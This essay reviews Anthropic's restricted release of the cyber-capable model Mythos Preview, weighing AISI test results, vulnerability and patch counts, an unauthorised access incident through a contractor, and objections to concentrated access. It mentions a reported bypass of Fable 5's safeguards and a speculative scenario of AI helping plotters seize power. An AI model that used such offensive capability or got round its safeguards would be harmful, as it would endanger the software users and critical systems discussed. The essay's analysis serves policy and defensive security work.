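Outsiders could check little of this in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws and Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest. For some of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

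AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether well-defended companies were at risk.

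In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulation built around industrial equipment, which no model had done before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, identifies this stronger version as the one Glasswing partners had been using since April. The earlier test results, on which much of the spring's debate relied, therefore understated the capabilities of the partners' model.

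Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's bug reports. By the April launch they had reviewed 198, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. But in a larger sample in May, about three in ten of the real flaws that had been rated high or critical turned out to be less serious. The April reports may have been the best ones.

Mozilla's experience is better evidence of practical value, since Mozilla fixed what it found. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two releases earlier. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but saw no new kinds of flaw among its findings. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability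 and four false alarms from the model. Their lead saw no evidence that it did better than the AI scanners they already used.

Epoch AI found clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead in building exploits than in finding flaws. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. Twenty-one large organisations also published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders a great deal of free computing to search for them, and the security firm Aisle claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the showcased flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. That would still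 help defenders who have more reports than their staff can handle.

### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners may use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their most important systems, and the other organisations may scan both their own code and open-source code. Anthropic expected the work to include testing finished programs without their source code and simulating attacks on the partners' systems.

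Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, which would pay for about 5,000 searches at the cost of the OpenBSD search. After the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) they send to the model and $125 per million it produces. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to two programmes through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

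The published requirements to share information are light. Partners exchange information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose, and it published an update after 45 days. It also suggested that an independent body that includes companies and governments might eventually be a better place for the work.

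Anthropic said less about how it chose the participants. In April its only stated criterion was that an organisation build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations. It said that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not list. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, fields that the first group had barely covered. The White House had objected to wider access, and Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, among others, for several weeks before expanding.

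The additions brought the total to about 200 organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. The criterion is sensible, but without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic applied it well or which heavily used projects it passed over.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic argues that other developers will soon have models like Mythos Preview, and that giving it to everyone at once would arm attackers sooner. It says that if the organisations whose software most people depend on get the model first, they can repair that software before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic therefore concludes that access should start small and widen as safeguards improve.

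Anthropic had good reason to expect the capability to spread. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every large developer is pursuing. In May AISI reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast cyber skills were growing. In June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. By October, Ament and colleagues were building Firefox exploits with the open-weight GLM-5.3, so the forecast was, if anything, too slow. Faster spread strengthens the case for hurrying, but it also shortens the head start that restriction can provide.

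Fixing the most widely used software first protects the people who depend on it only once the fixes reach them. In the image-library example, the browser's maker is the kind of firm that Glasswing admits, but the hospitals would still wait five months for the fix to reach their workstations.

The claim that wide release would arm attackers rests on the experience of the engineers who woke up to finished exploits, and on Anthropic's admission in May that no developer's safeguards were strong enough. Sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI replies that the comparison used either the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models were near the top score. On newer and harder tests, the version that partners had was well ahead. These results contradict the claim that the two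 models were equal, but they don't show how much damage an open release of Mythos Preview would have done.

Carlini and colleagues also discuss fuzzers, a precedent that favours openness. When the first fuzzers ran at scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a mainstay of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to go the same way eventually, and argue for restriction only during the transition. However, a fuzzer usually finds a crash that a skilled person must still turn into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can both find the flaw and develop the attack.

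All of this is an argument for delay, and the delay is worth about as much as defenders manage to repair while it lasts.

### Finding outran fixing

Apart from its partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic published these results on 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of all severities | 23,019 | |
| High or critical in the model's estimate | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
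| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Some of the 530 reports went to maintainers without a human check, so they are not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed that 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported in 281 projects and 97 had been patched.

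The model found the flaws within weeks, but the remaining steps needed people. Someone at Anthropic or at one of six outside security firms had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was, check for an existing fix and write a report that a maintainer could use. The maintainer, often a volunteer and already tired of worthless AI-generated reports, then had to design a patch. Anthropic said the number of patches was also low because many reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period and because it could miss fixes that maintainers had shipped without an announcement.

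Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. It ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. The comparison is rough because these fixes may have been easier or less important. But the customers had the authority and the staff to change the code, which seems to have mattered more than having the better model. Organisations of this kind may gain more from a good public model than from restricted access to the best one.

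Glasswing's partners also repair their own products. After a month, they had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 400 of these, plus 1,600 less severe bugs. Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

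Open-source software still has a backlog of unpatched flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the programme, which now covers flaws found by all Claude models. On 2 November it showed 37,966 candidate flaws, 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and 629 patches. The share of reported flaws with a patch had risen from 6 per cent in May to 12 per cent. Maintainers had answered 3,635 of the reports, or 71 per cent.

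By then the 90-day period explained little of the delay in patching. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have lacked a patch more than five months later. The real share is uncertain, because Anthropic has removed duplicates and may have missed unannounced fixes. The head start did some good, because maintainers who had a report could fix the flaw before anyone else found it, but for much of that time known flaws were still waiting to be fixed.

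### What Anthropic's own counts leave out

Nearly all these figures come from the company whose policy they are meant to justify. Some of their weaknesses come from how terms are defined. A finding on the dashboard counts as valid if an outside firm could confirm that the bug was real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. A flaw counts as patched once the project releases a fix after receiving the report, and nobody tracks how many users have installed it.

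Anthropic also projected in May that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws rated high or critical would be confirmed. This assumes that the 1,752 its reviewers had examined were typical of the rest. They may not have been, since the programme puts the most serious findings first.

Most reports never went through the independent check that produced the 90.6 per cent figure. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. By November direct reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087, and these may contain false positives, according to the dashboard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the November update lowered three of the totals after the company found that many reported findings duplicated others of its own. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the totals publicly, but the correction also shows how much the counts depend on its own record-keeping.

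Public verification has been slow. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's ledger of hashes nearly three weeks after the ledger launched. It found 27 fixed vulnerabilities, although the dashboard announcement had claimed 88 published advisories, and the one numbered vulnerability in the original April announcement was missing. Part of this delay is an intended result of coordinated disclosure. The November dashboard lists many more findings with names and public records, which outsiders can examine individually.

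More careful counting wouldn't settle the argument about access, because there is nothing to compare the counts with. They don't show how many of these flaws Opus 4.6 would have found on the same budget, how many of them attackers would have found if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, or how many fixes a few thousand more defenders would have produced. An independent group could at least answer the question about Opus 4.6 by running both models on the same code with the same budget.

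### Outsiders on the first day

Restricted access also depends on the model staying with the people chosen to have it. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private online group interested in unreleased AI models had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Tech Brew (2026), the group told Bloomberg that it had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme. CISA, the American cyber agency, did not yet have access to the model.

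The group got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined this person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company to locate the model. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had reached beyond the supplier's environment. Cristina Criddle wrote in the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *AI arms race*, that the incident raised concerns about whether Anthropic could keep its technology from bad actors.

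This went badly as a test of restricted access. About 50 organisations had the model, but their employees and suppliers' staff could also reach it, and one of those people was enough for the group to get in. Nobody had to defeat a launch partner's security or steal the model's weights. The outcome was harmless more because of the group's motives than because of Anthropic's controls. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service with the same access would not have given a journalist a demonstration, so we can't infer the total number of cases from the one we know about.

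Keeping the model closed did let Anthropic cut the outsiders off once it found the account they were using. But the group says it used the model for two weeks, when very few people were meant to have access, and the public learned of this from the press. Quadrupling the number of organisations with access in June made the same kind of failure more likely, unless the new security requirements were much better than the old arrangements.

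### From a list of partners to tiers of access

Anthropic said in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities, and it never presented 50 or 200 organisations as enough. It also said that its own support would shift from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

A week later Anthropic released the model in two versions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5, a public version that hands cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. On 12 June, Red Hot Cyber reports, Anthropic suspended both versions under a US government order. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. For partners in other countries, access depended on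 the US government as well as on Anthropic.

In August Anthropic began to give more organisations the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. That is much harder for someone who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches. Business customers could now use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned, and Anthropic was working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. It also set aside $35 million in credits for people repairing open-source software. These measures were better suited to the problem shown by the May figures.

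On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Existing partners move to the top tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out criteria for each tier, including security controls such as managed devices and limits on who can use the model. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier, where an organisation may approve up to 25 users. Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which also includes Mythos models but permits less. In late November Anthropic offered vetted users a newer model (*Claude Mythos 5.2*) at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

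The admission criteria changed along with the structure. In June an organisation qualified because many people depended on its code. The top tier is now for teams that need to run especially risky tests, for example on power grids or the systems that move money between banks. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and most operators that do so are supposed to use Defense Access, for which Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

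## April to June 2026: objections to a small circle of holders

In April, Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to receive the model, and people outside that group objected within days. Some worried about the organisations still waiting for access, and others about what the chosen firms would gain. Some disliked one company making the choice, or expected problems if many defenders came to depend on a single provider. These objections often appear together, but giving everyone the model would address only some of them.

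### Those left waiting

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* objects on behalf of schools, hospitals and utilities. They can't afford the best defences, and many run old systems that no longer get patches. A large vendor's repairs to its current products don't help a hospital whose scanner runs on software the vendor abandoned years ago.

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at Aisle, argues in an interview with Help Net Security that small companies may gain the most from a capable model because they have no spare engineers. A big company without the model can put more engineers on the problem. She also gives the best argument for restriction, which is that such a model lets almost anyone use years of expertise, and access controls slow its spread even if they don't stop determined attackers. But she says defenders are always short of time, people and tools, while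 budgets and purchasing rules rarely hold attackers back.

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) describes a handful of the largest lenders using Mythos Preview in May and patching in days weaknesses they might once have left for weeks. The large banks passed on some of what they learned. Smaller banks had no access, but access alone would have been of limited help because they also lacked the computing power and found the price a barrier. In June, Anthropic invited states and other government agencies into a group of at most 100 members and offered credits to help with the cost. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) describes the offer, and $100,000 buys about five searches on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD run.

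The best reply to the exclusion argument comes from within the health sector. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share warnings about attacks, cautioned that widening access too soon could let the model leak. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports that the group pointed to Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that criminals used against hospitals for years. Hospitals patch slowly, so a leak could hurt them more than a few months' wait. Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam made a similar point to SC Media, in *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. He said each new partner means more access to control and more damage if the controls fail. But in the same article, Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security firm, complained that everyone else was "still outside the club".

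How much an organisation loses by waiting depends on whether it could have used the model. A school with no programmers would gain little from a model that finds flaws in source code. It needs its suppliers to act or someone to replace its old machines. But the maker of hospital workstations in the image-library example has its own code and engineers, and could have spent its five months of waiting on repairs. Independent researchers also have the necessary skill, which goes unused when they are excluded. The objection is therefore strongest for skilled people at organisations that look unimportant, and a list based on the size of the user base will tend to miss them.

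Partners could have helped outsiders by sharing what they found. But TechTarget cites a Reuters report that Anthropic changed its confidentiality rules only in late May, seven weeks into the programme, to let partners share threat information with outsiders at their own discretion.

### What early holders gain

Just Security also predicts that restricted access will change who runs the world's computers. Firms with early access would make their products safer, and organisations that can't defend their own servers would move to those firms' cloud services. Even Chinese and Russian organisations might have to buy from Glasswing partners to benefit. Just Security says this shift would do some good, because many organisations badly need to change how they protect their networks, but it would leave a few large companies responsible for everyone else's security.

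Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) extends the worry to competition among AI developers. One of its examples is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it notified users when their requests were passed to a weaker model, except in cases of suspected distillation. Researchers saw the exception as an attempt to hobble open-source AI, and two days later Anthropic apologised and began notifying users in those cases too. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, but it is also a cheap way for competitors to catch up, so a rule against it serves the developer's business as well as public safety.

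Expertise might also concentrate among the early holders. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, concluded from its work that the harness "is the bit that lasts" and should work with any model. A newcomer given access later would still lack the harness that an early holder had spent the spring building.

But that kind of knowledge is hard to keep inside a company, and the partners made little effort to do so. Cloudflare publicly described its harness, including the separate agents that map the code, look for one kind of flaw each, and try to disprove each finding. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Cisco published an open-source blueprint for using advanced models in security work. Open-source security groups had also taken part from the beginning.

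Neither Just Security nor Stimson has figures showing that customers moved because of Glasswing, so the market-power objection is still a forecast. Its strength depends mostly on how long restriction lasts. A few months' advantage in patching probably won't reshape the software industry, but several years of it, renewed with each new model, might. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction the norm for such models.

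### One company's judgement

In the Fortune article *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab on "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". Iwry objects that nobody elected the people making these choices and that the public cannot hold them to account. He leaves open whether Anthropic chose well. Until recently, finding zero-days in every major operating system within weeks was work for the best-funded intelligence agencies.

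A separate article in Just Security argues that nothing in the Mythos precedent would stop the next developer, if less careful, from selling a model with the same abilities to everyone or publishing its weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* makes a similar argument, calling Anthropic's restraint commendable but no substitute for a system of governance.

People who study how AI could help someone seize power take this worry further. Coups have often depended more on timing than on numbers, because the plotters only need to stop others from reacting at the decisive moment. A model that can break into communications or automated military systems might let a smaller, less skilled group do this. Restricting the model keeps it from most would-be plotters and gives the operators of important networks time to fix them. But it also lets one company decide which networks get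 fixed first, and gives a plotter an obvious organisation to infiltrate or pressure. The scenario is speculative, and AISI's spring tests could not establish that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks, which ought to include a competent army's systems.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company did not act alone. Nolan cites reporting that it had warned American officials about the model at least a month earlier. More importantly, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would also have been a private decision by the same executives, and much harder to reverse. The objection therefore supports public rules about release, without favouring strict or loose ones.

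A government that takes over the decision may also misuse that power. In March the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company had clashed publicly with the administration over military use of its models. Stimson warns that officials can use safety reviews and export controls to punish a company they dislike. Some people who object to private power would object even more to a government with that kind of control.

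### Depending on one provider

Restricted models have a single point of failure by design, since every user reaches the model through its developer and loses access if the developer stops providing it. This happened in June. According to Stimson, Amazon told White House officials on 12 June about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and because Anthropic could not readily comply, it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal cut off many allied governments that had done nothing wrong and that, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, were already relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

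Baloo advises security chiefs to treat their reliance on a few AI providers like any other supply risk. A provider cannot switch off a model that runs on the defender's own computers.

Defenders also need the ability to cut off access, as Anthropic did when outsiders got in through a supplier in April. The same control lets a provider cut off a ransomware gang or an allied cyber agency, and no one has designed a version that can be used only against the gang.

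A defender can reduce the risk by having a second closed provider. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted in May that OpenAI's model was already on general sale. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts on AISI's simulated company network, while the early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three. Glasswing's partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 would be a weaker backup for them, but still a usable one. For a foreign government, though, two American providers may offer no more protection than one, because both are subject to the same laws.

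### Hugging Face's case for openness

The fullest positive argument for sharing came from Hugging Face, which runs the leading website for publishing open-weight models. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 21 April, argues that the Mythos results came from a whole system, not the model alone: a lot of computing power, a model trained on large amounts of software-related data, a harness built for finding and fixing flaws, speed, and some freedom to act without a person's approval. If that is right, withholding one model withholds only one part of the system. Other people can build the rest around a smaller model, and if they know security well, they may get similar results for less money.

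Hugging Face then divides security work into detection, verification, coordination and patch propagation. In a closed product, the vendor does all four because nobody else can see or change the code. Hugging Face calls this software vendor a single point of failure, whereas Baloo's worry is about the model's provider. In an open project, different people can do each part of the work. A student might notice a flaw and a professional might reproduce it. The Linux kernel's security team or a similar group could then tell those affected, and each company that uses the code could update its own copy.

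Hugging Face argues that keeping source code secret protects closed products less than it used to, because AI systems increasingly help people understand compiled programs without the source. Much of the software in older devices is closed and no longer maintained, so attackers may soon be able to study it when nobody is left to repair it. Companies that reward programmers for how many features they ship may also use AI to produce flawed code faster, in products where only the company can find the flaws.

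Hugging Face prefers semi-autonomous agents, which use a fixed set of tools and need a person's approval for some steps, to fully autonomous ones. It argues that with open components, that person can read the logs and see why the agent acted. An organisation can also run the whole system on its own machines, so that confidential code never goes to an outside provider.

The argument has a gap because open code, open tools and open models are different things. The point about many hands concerns open code, which people can examine with a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Distributing the work also has a limit, because any number of people can look for flaws in an open project, but usually only its maintainers can accept a fix. Maintainers were already behind on Anthropic's reports, and more people searching would have made the queue longer unless some of them also wrote good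 patches and helped check them. The essay still has a good but narrower case for open models, based on privacy, inspection and independence from a provider, though it says little about attackers gaining the same privacy and independence.

Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Aisle argues on its website that defenders don't need expensive models, but the article promotes a system the company sells, which works with many models. Anthropic had an interest too, since it charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its best public model. Nolan mentions analysts who dismissed limited releases as largely marketing. Because nearly everyone with relevant data was selling something, the details of the tests matter more than the headlines about them.

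### Recognising a flaw in supplied code

Stanislav Fort, Aisle's founder and chief scientist, ran the most widely cited test, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, many of them open-weight. For a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, he supplied the single function that contained it, explained what the function did, and said which value came from the network. All eight models found the flaw in one attempt, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

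The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem. Another, Qwen3 32B, had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but declared the OpenBSD code robust. Fort's prompts often contained hints, such as suggesting that the model consider numbers that wrap round past their maximum, which is central to the OpenBSD flaw. He describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would do unaided.

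After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check on more models and published the results. Six models examined the repaired code three times each and raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. Commenters on the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that the original test gave the small models very little code to examine, while Mythos Preview had searched far more.

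False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones produces 6,670 reports, of which ten are real. A maintainer would have to read 667 reports for each real flaw. If the model flags only 1 per cent of the sound functions, the total drops to about 110 reports, and one in eleven is real. (A freshly repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one, so ordinary code would probably set off fewer false alarms than Fort's test did.)

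Supplying the function also means that someone has already decided this code deserves attention, which is much of the work. The flaw may also depend on a limit set in a different file, which the model would have to know to look for. Spencer Whitman of the AI security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and then proving that they led to a real exploit. He said Anthropic claimed Mythos Preview had done both by itself.

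Despite this, people including Bruce Schneier, Gary Marcus and Cal Newport cited the test, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* states that Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's anecdotes with smaller, cheaper models, but does not mention that Aisle had given those models the code. Fort was more careful, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree".

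### Searching a whole codebase

Fort then tried the harder problem with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, described in *System Over Model*. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on each file, covering what it does and where outside data enters. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds, and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner goes through every file rather than choosing promising ones, and it does not run any code.

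Fort first checked it on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, which has 1,653 lines, before and after the repair. Three of the open-weight models had also taken part in his earlier test, so the two sets of results can be compared:

| Model | Flaw found, function supplied | Repair recognised, function supplied | Flaw found, whole file | Repair recognised, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
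| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three runs per model are too few to prove much, but the direction of the results is plausible. The scanner helped one weak model, GPT-OSS-20b, a good deal by stopping its false alarm, though it also led the model to miss one flaw. It hardly helped another, Qwen3 32B, which found the flaw less often in the longer file. Recognising the repair meant only that the scanner did not report this particular flaw again, so it could still have raised false alarms about something else in the file.

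Next Fort ran the scanner over the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest current model. The run took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, many of them wrong. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. By the time he published, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one bug near the showcased flaw, and the security team was investigating a 26-year-old memory error. Model use for the whole project, which also included a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

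This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody told the scanner where to look, but it shows a more modest ability. The scanner found one confirmed bug and a few candidates, far fewer than thousands of zero-days, and the price excludes the labour of professional security researchers. Its prompts covered only memory errors in C and C++. Of 15 flaws that Aisle had earlier found in OpenSSL, an encryption library, it reliably found only a handful, and some of the others went undetected by every model.

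Aisle has also pointed to FreeBSD's security notices for April, where its researchers and Anthropic's were each credited in three, counting one from late March. The comparison is weak because the notices credit Claude without naming the version, Aisle used its full commercial system, and most of what Mythos Preview had found was still secret.

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by another security company, Vidoc Security, describes a test that used stronger public models than Fort's first test and gave them less help. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, a free coding agent, and told them which file to examine but not which function. The model divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece and could consult the rest of the code.

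Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, as well as a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, that could make a program trust a forged certificate. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, and it did so in every run. Neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another encryption library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model found a missing check in the right place but misidentified its purpose, so it got the consequences wrong.

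Vidoc did not try to build exploits and gives no false-alarm rate. Each file cost up to $30 to scan. At that price, scanning a kernel the size of FreeBSD's would cost about $1 million, so someone must choose which files to scan. Vidoc chose files with known flaws. Anthropic's harness also ranked files before searching them, but without advance information about which ones were flawed. Vidoc concludes that companies' real difficulty is checking and prioritising what models find, and offers its own product for doing so.

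The third test isolates the harness's contribution. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared Opus 4.7 with five Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. The models had to find one famous flaw, crackaddr, in four forms of the code: the original source, a rewritten version, a compiled program and a deliberately scrambled compiled program. The code is short and self-contained, so the models did not have to search a large program. Every form contained the flaw, so the test could not measure false alarms.

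In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the open-weight models generally did much worse than Opus 4.7. They took more steps and were slower to write a small program to check their own answers. Iozzo then added a harness that directed the analysis, which closed most of the gap over ten runs per model and sample. GLM-5.1 matched Opus 4.7 throughout. It shares its base model with the weaker GLM-5, so Iozzo attributes the difference between the two to later training rather than size or design. All the models recognised the original crackaddr from their training data, so the three altered forms are more informative. Matching Opus 4.7 on one small puzzle is still some way short of matching Mythos Preview.

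Niels Provos, a veteran security engineer, had a personal reason to investigate the OpenBSD flaw, since he had committed the faulty code in November 1998. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes the open workflow he built and used with GLM-5.1. He had hoped to run everything on his own workstation, but a smaller model couldn't manage the workflow, so GLM-5.1 ran on its developer's machines. Provos's *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* reports that he confirmed the OpenBSD flaw with Opus 4.6, which he steered by hand. A maintainer who needs rented machines, a closed model and Provos's experience is less independent than the phrase "any model" implies.

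### Exploits and expertise

None of these tests shows a small or public model finding an unknown flaw in a large program and turning it into a working exploit by itself. Fort told his models which protections were absent and asked them to reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. They did this quite well, but none arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested alternatives that he did not test.

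Anthropic found a similar divide using 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model it tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards an exploit. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though the benchmark's creators checked the results. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on the best models, but argues that defenders need to do this less often than they need to find and patch flaws. His point about patching is reasonable, though maintainers still need exploits to decide which reports to handle first.

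Early users' experience with restricted models lends some support to Hugging Face's claim about systems. Axios found that security vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their output. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, called Mythos extremely powerful for auditing source code but less so for confirming exploits, and said the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of a finding.

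Later results suggest that the strongest restricted model is not always the best tool. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers one common kind of flaw, which lets a user open another person's records by changing an identifier. Mythos found 13.9 per cent of these flaws, and 80 per cent of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5, a newer public model, found 38.2 per cent with almost the same accuracy. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in 88.9 per cent of its reports but found only 6.7 per cent of the flaws. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and tested only one kind of flaw. Some of the public models came out after the spring, so the results don't show what outsiders could have used in April.

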